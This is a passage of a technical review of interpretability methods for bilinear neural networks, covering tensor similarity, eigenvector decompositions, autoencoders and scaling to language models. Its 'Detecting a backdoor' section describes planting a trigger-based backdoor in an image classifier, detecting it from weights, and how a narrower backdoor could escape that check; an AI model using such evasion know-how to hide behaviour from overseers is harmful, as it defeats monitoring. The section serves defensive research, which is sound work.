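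Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose a metric for which the inner product of two tensors equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs. If every input is an independent Gaussian variable with mean zero and variance 1, and A and B are fully symmetric in their n input modes, then

$$\mathbb E\,\langle f_A(x),f_B(x)\rangle=\sum_{m=0}^{\lfloor n/2\rfloor}c_{n,m}\,\langle\tau^mA,\tau^mB\rangle,\qquad c_{n,m}=\binom{n}{2m}^2\big((2m-1)!!\big)^2(n-2m)!.$$

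Here τ is a partial trace, which sets the indices of two input modes equal and sums over them, and τᵐ does this for m pairs. The double factorial (2m − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2m − 1, and equals 1 when m is 0.

The formula follows from Isserlis's theorem, by which the average of a product of such Gaussian variables is the number of ways to pair them so that each pair contains the same variable twice. A pair can join a mode of A to a mode of B, or two modes of the same tensor. Here m is the number of pairs inside A, which must equal the number inside B, and the coefficient c is the number of pairings for each value of m.

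For one output of a single bilinear layer, with symmetric interaction matrices Q and Q′, this becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[(x^{\mathsf T}Qx)(x^{\mathsf T}Q'x)\big]=2\langle Q,Q'\rangle+\operatorname{tr}Q\,\operatorname{tr}Q'.$$

The interaction matrices of x₁² and x₂² have no nonzero entries in common, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Gaussian similarity is ⅓. It is positive because neither output is ever negative, so their product is positive on average. For two layers, the coefficients are 24, 72 and 9. For x₁⁴ + 0.1x₂⁴, they give an average squared output of 24.24 + 72.72 + 10.89 = 107.85, which was used to calculate the 9.9% error above.

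The trace terms become more important with depth. For the function x₁ⁿ, the term without traces accounts for two thirds of the average squared output with one layer, 23% with two layers and 2% with three layers. Leaving out the traces is therefore a modest change for one layer but can be a drastic one for three.

A polynomial whose average squared value is zero must be zero everywhere, so the Gaussian metric keeps the full guarantee, including for the zero network. But the published recursion doesn't compute this metric for a stack, because it uses only the tree's own pairing and has no trace terms. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say their experiments use contraction algorithms like this one. For one layer, adding the missing term would be easy, because the trace of an output's interaction matrix is Σ_h D_kh (L_h·R_h), where L_h and R_h are rows of L and R.

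A constant input also needs separate treatment. A network that always returns 1 has an average squared output of 1, but treating the constant input as another Gaussian variable would give 3.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how well tensor similarity tracks behaviour on non-Gaussian inputs, using one-layer networks that had to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They trained five networks on each of nine input distributions, saved 14 checkpoints of each network, and compared tensor similarity with the cosine similarity of the outputs across pairs of checkpoints. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions.

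It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10. They explain that the network learns never to pick the fourth position, so many of its weights hardly affect the result. The size of that input may also be a reason, because a weight on x₄² is multiplied by 100 in every example, while the metric treats it like any other weight. Both explanations involve inputs that are unevenly spread over directions, and images are spread much more unevenly than these four numbers.

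### Experiments with one bilinear layer

Three of the four main experiments, on either SVHN or modular addition, used a single bilinear layer. Full and layerwise symmetrisation are the same for a single layer, so the guarantee applies to these experiments.

In the first experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues made an SVHN classifier forget a digit. They trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then added the digits 5 to 9 one at a time. They then trained it on all ten digits as a control, removed the 9, and finally restored it. Each stage lasted 20 epochs. Tensor similarity between checkpoints showed a block pattern that separated the stages with the 9 from those without it. The pattern appeared only weakly in the cosine similarity of the weight matrices and in CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares which inputs two models treat as alike.

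We can also compare just the part of the tensor for one output. For the output 9, this part in the training stage that left out 9s resembled its counterparts in the stages before the network had seen any 9s. All of these were nearly perpendicular to those from the stages that included 9s. In the control stage, this part stayed close to what it was in the stage before, so continued training alone didn't cause the change.

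A further test used a second network, trained from a different random start. Its tensor after learning the 9, minus its tensor before, represents the change. Comparing the first network with this difference gave almost the same pattern of learning, forgetting and recovery. This result is more impressive because networks with different random starts usually have no matching hidden units, so comparing their weight matrices entry by entry would mean little. However, showing the network some nines would also have revealed that it had forgotten the digit.

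Accuracy on the training task is less informative in the second experiment, which is about grokking. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to generalise. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden units to add two numbers modulo 113, using 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, for 100,000 steps. Each input number was encoded as 113 values, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. Training accuracy became perfect almost at once, and validation accuracy later jumped from chance to perfect.

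The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, corresponding to the initial network, the memorising network and the final solution. The tensor kept changing after validation accuracy became perfect. The frequencies the network uses to represent the numbers stabilised only near the end of training. The loss reached its lowest point at about the same time, so the loss curve also indicated that training wasn't finished.

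Many of the weights in this comparison can't matter for the task. With 226 inputs, there are 25,651 different products of two inputs. In 12,656 of them, the two inputs stand for different values of the same number, so at least one is always zero. Two networks could therefore differ in nearly half of their quadratic coefficients and still give the same answer to every possible sum.

### Detecting a backdoor

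The third experiment tests the main argument for working from weights. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor in an SVHN classifier by continuing its training on data in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The classifier then labelled 96% of images with the diamond as 9. Accuracy on clean images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, so ordinary tests gave little sign of the backdoor.

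The measure of change is the average similarity between checkpoints from the same side of the attack (both before or both after) minus the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides. A larger value means a clearer separation between the network before and after the attack.

| What is compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
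| Composed tensor | 0.24 |
| Composed tensor, output 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The composed tensor shows the change more clearly than clean images do, and this doesn't require knowing the trigger. Looking only at the output for class 9 does require knowing the target, but with ten classes one can check them all.

It's less clear how useful this would be to someone who suspects a backdoor, because calculating the separation requires trusted checkpoints from before the attack and knowing when the attack began. Some of the 0.24 could also come from the additional training itself. Training for equally long on clean images would show how much, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't report that comparison for this experiment. The measures may not share a scale, so 0.24 against 0.15 doesn't mean that one is 60% more sensitive. A change in similarity also doesn't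 reveal the diamond. The researchers say their experiments demonstrate detection more thoroughly than attribution to particular components.

A narrower backdoor might go undetected. The change of −2.56(u·x)⁴ described earlier reverses the sign of the output at x = u, but the ordinary cosine between the two tensors is 0.99995. The Gaussian metric is even less sensitive to it, since the root-mean-square change in the output on Gaussian inputs is only 0.04%. Because this metric averages over all inputs, a high similarity doesn't rule out a large change at particular inputs.

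### A two-layer language model

Only the fourth experiment used more than one layer, and those were all attention layers, not the bilinear layers discussed so far. In bilinear attention, the network multiplies two linear attention patterns entry by entry instead of applying the usual softmax, so each layer is a degree-five polynomial of its input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model with 2.9 million parameters on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large text collection, and compared 101 checkpoints using five measures.

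They report that tensor similarity showed distinct phases of training with sharp transitions between them, while existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. The model's predictions of common short word sequences kept changing through most of training, which suggests that the model was still developing. They don't identify what changed at the transitions.

One of the other measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs. If tensor similarity had used the full Gaussian metric, the two measures should have agreed closely, apart from sampling noise and any differences in how the inputs were generated. They may differ because tensor similarity omits trace terms and pairings. Trace terms can make different functions look more alike, as with x₁² and x₂², so a measure without them would show sharper boundaries.

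Some of the boundaries could then reflect weight changes that don't change the function, as in the zero network. Computing the missing terms for a small two-layer stack and comparing the results with sampled outputs would show how large this effect is in trained networks.

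## What have the components been read as?

Researchers have read the components of bilinear image classifiers as pen strokes, edges and whole digits, and those of small language models as rules about words. Most of these readings came from looking at pictures or lists of words. The better-supported readings come from networks with a single bilinear layer, where the right answer was known or someone changed the input to test a component. Gauderis and colleagues point out that decomposing a network is only one stage, and that describing the parts and validating the descriptions need separate treatment.

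### How an eigenvector becomes a picture

For one bilinear layer, Pearce and colleagues choose an output direction, such as the weights that produce the score for the digit 5. The eigenvectors of that direction's interaction matrix (see the first section) split the score into terms λ_m(v_m·x)², ranked by the size of their eigenvalues. In an image classifier, the embedding weights turn each eigenvector into a picture with positive weights on some pixels and negative weights on others.

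If p is an image's overlap with the positive region and n its overlap with the negative region, the term is λ(p − n)². An image that fills only the positive region gives the same value as one that fills only the negative region, and an image that fills both equally gives zero, so these pictures are not templates, though they are easily mistaken for them. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. The sign of λ alone determines whether the term raises or lowers the score.

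On MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of each class shows a curve typical of that digit or resembles the whole digit. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detect the bottom segment. Negative eigenvectors often mark a stroke that would turn the digit into another one, such as a pattern in the first negative eigenvector of 4 that would probably make it a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detect edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs.

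The picture of a single eigenvector can still be misleading. *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, shows that the three images that most activate the first positive eigenvector for the class 1 are all 4s. The first negative eigenvector responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so their contributions probably cancel on a 4. Another eigenvector for the same class contains two 1s with different slants, one in its positive region and one in its negative region.

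The pictures also depend on how the network was trained. Without regularisation, the eigenvectors put large weights on rarely lit pixels near the border. Adding Gaussian noise during training removes most of these large weights. In the 2024 experiments, it also raised validation accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. The effect of noise on rank is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, but they report in their appendix that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduces it.

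A higher-order SVD can supply an output direction when nobody has chosen one. Pearce and colleagues flatten the layer's tensor into a matrix whose rows are indexed by output. The SVD of this matrix pairs each output direction with an interaction matrix, which again splits into eigenvectors. On MNIST, the most important output direction separates digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The second depends on the orientation of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much easier to interpret than the digits themselves, but expect the method to be more useful when there are many classes.

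### How stable the eigenvectors are, and how many the network needs

Pearce and colleagues trained five networks of each size and compared their eigenvectors. The top eigenvectors had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, with higher similarity for larger networks. Two random directions in the space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 0.03, though smooth pictures of strokes would overlap more by chance. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports lower similarities, of 0.5 to 0.6, between the top eigenvectors of networks with very different widths (30 and 300).

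A few eigenvectors per digit are enough for nearly full accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, keeping ten per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. At width 300, this keeps 100 of the 3,000 squared terms across the ten classes. Pearce and colleagues later reported a drop of 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors per digit.

These results show that the leading directions are reproducible and that the classifier depends on them, but not that people's descriptions of them are accurate. A direction could be just as stable and necessary if "top stroke of a 5" were a poor description of what it detects.

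### A hidden labelling rule

A task whose rule is known is a better test of a description. In 2023, Stephen Casper challenged researchers to work out the rule used to label a classifier's training images. An image was labelled "true" if it resembled a hidden target, here a 1, or the target's negative. This is the rule from the first section that needed biases. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods that required access to the data and a hint about what to look for.

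Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The leading eigenvector showed the hidden 1 in its positive region and the surrounding background in its negative region. The term squares the input's overlap with this eigenvector, so it is large for either the target or its negative, as the rule requires. This eigenvector alone was sufficient for the task. Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to fit accidents of the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

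Here the weights alone were enough to identify the correct rule. But the method doesn't work on Casper's original network, which wasn't bilinear, so the result is for a bilinear replacement. The task also suits the architecture unusually well, because one squared term can express almost the entire rule.

### Tasks with known algebra

Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, also used tasks with known answers, but they tested components by removing them. One network had to learn the sum of two interactions,

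$$y=x_1^{\mathsf T}Ax_2+x_2^{\mathsf T}Bx_3,$$

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are three blocks of the input. Both terms use x₂, so a network could easily mix them. In the bilinear network, each active hidden unit specialised in one of the two terms, and many units did nothing. In a ReLU network, most units responded to all three blocks.

Nema and colleagues then ranked the hidden units by their contribution to the first term and removed them one by one. The bilinear network lost nearly all its accuracy on the first term but kept over 90% of its accuracy on the second. The ReLU network lost accuracy on both terms together. This intervention confirms the units' role, though the target is a sum of products of linear functions, and each bilinear hidden unit computes such a product. The separation weakened as the rank of the matrices A and B increased from 1 to 4.

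They also give a theoretical reason for the separation. Suppose that training starts from small weights and reduces the squared distance between an interaction matrix and its target. If the two matrices share their singular vectors, the strength c_i of component i changes according to

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt}=-(a_i^2+b_i^2)(c_i-s_i).$$

Here s_i is the target strength of component i, and a_i and b_i measure how strongly the weights already represent it. No other component appears in the equation, so setting s_i to zero removes component i without affecting the rest. This independence depends largely on the assumption of shared singular vectors, since components could only mix if the vectors differed.

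Nema and colleagues' modular arithmetic results are harder to interpret. For addition modulo 97, each possible answer k has a table of scores for all pairs of inputs a and b. A table with 1 for every correct pair and 0 elsewhere has a Fourier spectrum spread evenly over 97 frequencies, with an entropy of ln 97, or 4.57. The bilinear network's entropy reached about 3.5, equivalent to about 33 equally strong frequencies, while the ReLU network's stayed below 2, equivalent to fewer than eight. The researchers conclude that the bilinear network came close to the true operation and the ReLU network memorised a few frequencies.

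But a few frequencies can be enough. The score

$$\cos\big(2\pi f(a+b-k)/97\big)$$

uses one frequency f, and for any f from 1 to 96 it is highest exactly when k is the right answer. Its entropy is only ln 2, or 0.69. Low entropy is therefore compatible with a perfect rule.

For multiplication, about 25 dimensions held 90% of the energy of the bilinear network's score tables. The exact table for a nonzero answer would need about 86 dimensions to reach 90%, because it has a single 1 in each nonzero row and column, so its singular values are almost all equal. The network learned a more compact table than the exact one, but Nema and colleagues don't identify the rule behind it.

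Nema and colleagues also tested whether networks could apply a learned step repeatedly. On a cycle of 400 numbers, the bilinear network predicted correctly for about 80 steps, while ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks failed within ten steps. In simulated rotations, the bilinear network kept the length of the orientation vector nearly constant for 200 steps. The rotation rule multiplies the current orientation by the angular velocity, so the architecture again matches the task. SwiGLU and GeGLU, which multiply but aren't fully bilinear, shared most of these advantages. Nema and colleagues caution that their results don't directly extend to perceptual tasks without such structure.

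### Changing the image

Pearce and colleagues tested their digit eigenvectors by using them to fool the classifier. They built a mask m_i to add to any image, choosing it so that it activates eigenvector v_i but none of the other leading eigenvectors in a chosen set. This matters because eigenvectors of different digits can overlap. Take v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding v₁ to the input would also raise the projection onto v₂ by 0.6. The mask (1, −0.75) raises the first projection by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. (In general, the masks come from the pseudoinverse of the matrix of eigenvectors.)

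Adding s copies of the mask changes the eigenvector's term by λ_i(s² + 2s v_i·x). If the eigenvalue is positive and s is large enough, this raises the score of the chosen digit. Masks built from eigenvectors for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and many of the wrong predictions were 3s. The masks do not look like a 3. Pearce and colleagues made them without training anything or running the network.

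A second mask, which used only border pixels that are lit in fewer than 1% of the images, was enough to cause misclassification in a network trained without noise. The researchers had noticed suspicious border weights by eye in the pictures of the eigenvectors, and the attack confirmed their prediction that the network relied on them. The mask for the 3 is weaker support for describing a direction in terms of strokes, because it confirms that the direction affects the score without testing what the direction represents in ordinary images.

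### Words and negation

A language model's inputs are tokens, which are words or parts of words, so one can often name them directly. *Weight-based Decomposition* searched a transformer with one bilinear layer, trained on TinyStories, for patterns that predict a quotation mark. For one attention head, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to patterns with a verb such as "say" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon. This count doesn't depend on picking good examples, because it covers all of the top 100.

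They also decomposed the output for "swim", after subtracting the average of nine other verbs to remove what all verbs share. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector responded to water in which nobody swims, such as rain and puddles. The top positive eigenvector responded both to "love to", which often precedes a verb, and to putting on clothes, which fits "swimsuit". The researchers named these eigenvectors from the texts that activated them most, and they call the results preliminary.

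Layers inside a deeper language model have no list of classes from which to take output directions, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, a common form of sparse dictionary learning, on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers in a six-layer TinyStories model. For an output feature with interaction matrix Q, the weight on a pair of input features with directions f_b and f_c is f_bᵀQf_c.

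Their main example has two output features in layer 4, which activate on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words like "bad" and "hurt". The two features point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.975.

The first of these features, called not-good, behaves like a gate. Input features that predict negative words have large positive interactions with features for negation, but neither kind interacts much with itself, so both must be present for not-good to activate. When the context predicts a bad word and the current word is "not", the layer shifts the prediction towards a good word.

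The eigenvalues have two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. A product of two features gives this pattern, since x₁x₂ can be written as a difference of two squares. If the sentiment and negation features are perpendicular and the eigenvectors lie exactly along their sum and difference, a sentiment feature of strength 1 contributes 0.31 − 0.33 = −0.02 by itself, and together with a negation feature of strength 1 it contributes 1.24. The eigenvectors are mixtures of sentiment and negation, so the description as a gate comes from expressing them in terms of the autoencoder's features.

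Pearce and colleagues compared the value from these two eigenvectors with the actual activation of the not-good feature. The correlation was 0.66 overall and 0.76 for large activations. They describe the circuit as cherry-picked. They don't report the direct test, which would be to remove the interactions and see whether the model stops reversing sentiment.

They also made a broader comparison in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. The average correlation with an output feature's activation was about 0.65 using one eigenvector, and most features exceeded 0.75 using two. These figures include only inputs on which the feature was active. Correlations were generally lower on other inputs, so the figures don't show that two eigenvectors can predict when a feature switches on.

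The result also depends on the autoencoder. In the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error of the autoencoder | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.59 |

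The bilinear layer was the same in every row, so whether it looks low-rank depends on which output directions one examines. These directions come from a dictionary fitted to data, and a dictionary trained only briefly could have made the same layer look hard to interpret.

### Eigenvectors of eigenvectors

*Weight-based Decomposition* extends the method to several layers by repeating it from output to input. In a two-layer network, each eigenvector of the second layer's interaction matrix is a direction in the first layer's output, so it has an interaction matrix of its own. Decomposing that matrix as well gives

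$$z=\sum_i\lambda_i\Big(\sum_j\mu_{ij}\,(w_{ij}\cdot x)^2\Big)^2,$$

where w_ij is the j-th first-layer eigenvector belonging to the i-th second-layer eigenvector. This formula is exact, but it doesn't scale well. At width 300, one class has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors with two layers and 27 million with three. The researchers expect the method to be useful for small models and unlikely to work for large ones without improvements.

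They applied it to a two-layer MNIST network. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch had sharp 6-like lines among its positive first-layer eigenvectors, and the negative branch had vague 6-like shapes among its negative ones. The researchers hypothesise that this helps the network reject lookalikes. An imperfect 6 would activate the vague shapes, which lower the score, without strongly activating the sharp lines, which raise it.

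The outer square complicates this account. The positive branch also has negative first-layer eigenvectors, which show vague shapes unlike a 6. If they dominate, the sum inside the bracket is negative but its square is positive, so they also raise the score for 6. Something must cancel this effect, perhaps the negative branch's sharp lines, which are also unlike a 6. Removing these groups one at a time would test this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

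### Atoms and digits in a three-layer network

For their three-layer χ-net, Dooms and colleagues used ODT, which avoids the growing tree by keeping one set of ordered directions per bond. They call the rows of the resulting embedding matrix atoms. Each atom is a pattern of pixels, and the layers above combine these patterns through their interaction matrices. A diagonal entry squares a value, and an off-diagonal entry multiplies two values, so each gates the other. Entries in the first row and column belong to the constant input and only add a value.

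Dooms and colleagues show the six most important atoms and interaction matrices at each level. Some atoms look roughly like digits and others like edge detectors. ODT kept the constant separate from the image patterns, although nothing in the algorithm requires this. The interaction matrices of the first two layers are sparse and mainly add up a few atoms, because the constant dominates them. The last layer's matrix is denser and multiplies many of these sums.

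To find patterns for each digit, the researchers took the eigenvectors of the last layer's interaction matrix for that class. Such an eigenvector v is a direction in the output of layer 2, y⁽²⁾, and has no picture of its own. If each earlier layer were linear apart from a constant, with matrices A₁ and A₂ and the embedding E, then

$$v\cdot y^{(2)}=\text{constant}+v^{\mathsf T}A_2A_1E\,x,$$

and the row vector vᵀA₂A₁E would be a picture in pixel space. With fully quadratic layers, v·y⁽²⁾ would be a polynomial of degree four in the pixels, which no single picture can represent. The tracing therefore relies on the first two layers being nearly linear.

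They are only roughly linear. The constant has 90% of the norm. The discarded interactions then have about 44% if the 90% refers to the norm itself (the squares of the two parts add up), or 32% if it refers to the squared norm. How much these interactions change the output depends on the images. Dooms and colleagues do not report how the traced value compares with the true v·y⁽²⁾ on test images.

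In the traced pictures, the top eigenvector of each class clearly looks like a typical digit, and the second often shows its most noticeable stroke. A negative eigenvector of 5 shows a stroke that closes the top part, which would make the digit look like a 9. Dooms and colleagues selected these patterns by eigenvalue and show the top one for all ten digits, so they didn't pick out the readable cases. But they judged the patterns by eye and did not test the effect of removing or altering individual ones. The method also treats two of the three layers as linear, so it cannot show how a network builds a feature from products of products.

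### Why the network chose 3 over 9

Dooms and colleagues used these patterns to explain one prediction. The image was a 3 that almost resembled a 9, possibly because of the conversion to greyscale. They measured how strongly the image matched each eigenvector and multiplied the result by the eigenvalue. (Their description doesn't mention squaring the match. An exact contribution to the last layer needs the square, since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary.)

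The largest positive contribution came from a pattern for 9, but many smaller negative contributions lowered the score for 9, and 3 scored slightly higher. Using only the strongest pattern would have given the wrong digit.

Pearce and colleagues found something similar in a single-layer network. A badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it as a 5 because negative eigenvectors suppressed that class the least. In a clearer case, the network labelled a 2 as a 7 because its flat top and steep slanted stroke matched the top eigenvector of 7.

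A few eigenvectors can therefore preserve average accuracy without explaining a close decision. One could test the explanation of the 3 by removing the negative patterns for 9 and rerunning the network. If the explanation is right, the prediction should change to 9.

### Quadratic components of activations

Bilinear autoencoders apply the same mathematics to a model's activations. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained them on activations from one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. Each component, or latent, has a matrix W_i and the value xᵀW_ix, where x is the activation. The matrix resembles an interaction matrix, but training fits it to recorded activations, so it describes patterns in them and isn't part of the language model's own computation.

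The autoencoder reconstructs all products of two activation entries, which form the matrix xxᵀ. At width 1,024, this matrix has about a million entries for every token. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing it down. If L and R are the autoencoder's input matrices and f is the vector of latent values, the squared error is

$$f^{\mathsf T}\big[(LL^{\mathsf T})\odot(RR^{\mathsf T})\big]f-2f^{\mathsf T}f+\lVert x\rVert^4.$$

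The entrywise product plays the same role here as in the recursion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues for comparing networks.

Quadratic latents can describe shapes that a single direction cannot. For example, x₁² + x₂² is constant on a circle, so one latent can cover a concept whose activations lie on a ring. Dooms and Gauderis combined related latents and plotted activations along the three most important eigenvectors of each combination. The first digits of years formed a circle away from the origin, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. They chose these examples as the most interesting of about 50 candidates, roughly half of which showed nonlinear structure.

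Because the projection is linear, they argue that any visible structure must already exist in the activations. But they plotted only the quarter of the inputs with the strongest response, and keeping the points with the largest x₁² + x₂² would produce a ring even from a shapeless cloud. A hole in the middle is therefore weak evidence of a circle, though selection alone would not put years in order or separate different uses of a word.

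*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compared three kinds of latents on Qwen 3.5. An atomic latent is a single square, a composite latent combines a few squares from a shared list, and a quadratic latent has no such restriction. The quadratic latents reconstructed the activations best and the atomic ones worst. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but the quadratic latents usually had high rank, so the low rank of the composite latents came from the restriction.

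The paper also proves that squared detectors are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions, but it applies the same threshold to a projection and to its square. A square exceeds ½ only when the projection's absolute value exceeds 0.71, so the squared detector has a stricter cutoff. If both detectors require a projection of the same size, the squared one accepts twice as many inputs from an evenly spread set as the linear one, because it responds to both signs.

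The names of the latents again come from examples. One latent separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows, and another responds to references to the United States. Across autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activations, individual latents agreed by 15–50%, while the subspaces they spanned together agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity was similar. A named latent may therefore have no counterpart in another autoencoder that describes the activations equally well.

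Both papers leave causal tests to future work. Neither reports removing a latent, or moving an activation along one of these curves, and then checking the language model's output.

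## How far does the method extend beyond small image classifiers?

A composed tensor can represent most of a language model. Besides bilinear layers, a language model has residual connections, attention and normalisation. Residual connections are already polynomial, and attention has a polynomial substitute. But the usual normalisation isn't polynomial, and deep stacks are hard to train without it.

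### Residual connections

In a transformer, each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Let B₁(x, x) and B₂(x, x) be the results of two symmetrised bilinear layers before this addition. The first layer passes on h = x + B₁(x, x), and the second returns h + B₂(h, h). Multiplying out gives

$$z=x+B_1(x,x)+B_2(x,x)+2B_2\big(x,B_1(x,x)\big)+B_2\big(B_1(x,x),B_1(x,x)\big).$$

The terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Each corresponds to one path through the network, except the fourth, which corresponds to two. The first term's path skips both layers. The fourth term multiplies the original input by the first layer's result, and it has a factor of 2 because either input of the second layer can receive that result. This makes six paths in total. A plain stack, without skip connections, has only the degree-4 term.

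If N paths reach a layer, the layer passes on all N and adds N² more by multiplying them in pairs.

| Layers | Highest degree | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,806 |
| 6 | 64 | 1.1 × 10¹³ |

With a constant 1 appended to the input, all these paths still fit into one tensor of order 2^L + 1. A path of degree m uses the constant in 2^L − m of the 2^L copies of the input. The bonds don't grow either, because x + B₁(x, x) has as many entries as x. ODT therefore still works if one treats the addition as part of the layer, but each direction it finds can mix many paths. Listing the paths separately would show whether a layer uses the token itself or an earlier layer's result, but this is practical only for two or three layers.

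The importance of each path depends on the size of the input. Take a stack whose input is a single number, and let both layers multiply the square of their input by 0.1. The output is

$$x+0.2x^2+0.02x^3+0.001x^4.$$

At x = 1, the linear path supplies 1 of the total 1.221. At x = 10, with the same weights, the four terms are 10, 20, 20 and 10.

### Normalisation

Small differences in input norm grow quickly through a deep stack of bilinear layers. In a plain six-layer stack without a constant, an input 10% longer than average produces an output about 446 times as large as the average one (1.1⁶⁴), and an input 10% shorter produces one about 1/850 as large. Residual connections reduce this effect for small inputs, where the linear path dominates, but not for large ones.

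Language models usually solve this by dividing each token's activations by their own root mean square. No polynomial can do this. Multiplying the activations by any positive number leaves the normalised vector unchanged, and a polynomial with that property must have the same value everywhere.

In a plain stack, normalising at every layer changes the size of the final output but not its direction, because dividing a bilinear layer's input by s divides its output by s². The composed tensor therefore still determines which class scores highest, but not by how much.

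Residual connections remove this advantage. Suppose that each layer normalises its input before multiplying, as is common in transformers. If s₁ is the root mean square of x and s₂ that of h, the two-layer expansion becomes

$$z=x+\frac{B_1(x,x)}{s_1^2}+\frac{B_2(x,x)}{s_2^2}+\frac{2B_2(x,B_1(x,x))}{s_1^2s_2^2}+\frac{B_2(B_1(x,x),B_1(x,x))}{s_1^4s_2^2}.$$

Each path keeps its own fixed tensor, but its weight in the sum changes with the input. One could replace s₁ and s₂ with typical values and decompose the resulting polynomial. The error would depend on how much s₁ and s₂ vary between tokens, which is easy to measure.

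Researchers have tried several substitutes for standard normalisation. The χ-net's fixed average can be folded into the weights exactly but doesn't control the scale of individual inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalised their two-layer attention-only model once, before the unembedding, by dividing the whole sequence by the root mean square of the first token's activations. Dividing every score in a sequence by the same number changes the model's confidence but not the order of its predictions. For a transformer with one bilinear layer, *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that removing normalisation altogether had no effect on validation loss. Neither model is deep enough to test whether these approaches would keep a long chain of products stable.

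### Attention as a polynomial

Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens i and j from a query, which is a linear function of x_i, and a key, which is a linear function of x_j. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average the values, which are linear functions of the tokens. Softmax uses exponentials and division, so it isn't polynomial.

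With bilinear attention, which multiplies two sets of scores instead, the output of one attention head at token i is

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}(x_i^{\mathsf T}Ax_j)\,(x_i^{\mathsf T}Bx_j)\,Vx_j,$$

where A and B each combine a query matrix with a key matrix, and V contains the values. Every term uses x_i twice and x_j three times, so the layer has degree five. The usual way of encoding word order, which rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, keeps the layer polynomial because a rotation is linear. The weights no longer add up to 1, however, and they can be negative.

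A stack of L such attention layers has degree 5^L. If a bilinear layer follows each attention layer, each pair multiplies the degree by ten, so six pairs have degree one million.

The tensor for a pair of tokens in an attention layer has order six, compared with three for a bilinear layer's tensor. At width 256, the attention tensor would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or about 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. Its factored form is small, since the model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues stores six 256 × 256 matrices per attention layer, compared with four in ordinary attention. Each of its eight 32-dimensional heads takes up to 32³ = 32,768 terms when written as a CP decomposition.

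Attention also breaks the symmetry that lets ODT use the same directions for every copy of a bond. The token that supplies the query and the token that supplies the key and value have different roles, and a direction can matter in one role but not the other. One could sum the Gram matrices for both roles to get a shared set of directions, but the published derivation of ODT covers only stacks of bilinear layers.

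The polynomial form can reduce computation on long texts. The product of two scores is the inner product of two outer products, one made from the queries and one from the keys. A head can therefore keep a running sum over earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair. With n tokens and heads of dimension d_h, this takes about n·d_h³ operations, compared with n²·d_h for comparing pairs. When d_h is 128, the running sum takes fewer operations for texts longer than about 16,000 tokens.

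### Cost at the width and depth of a language model

At width 4,096, ODT would need 275 GB for each dense layer tensor, as calculated earlier. The roughly 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per layer are less of a problem, since a processor performing 10¹³ operations per second would finish them in about half a minute.

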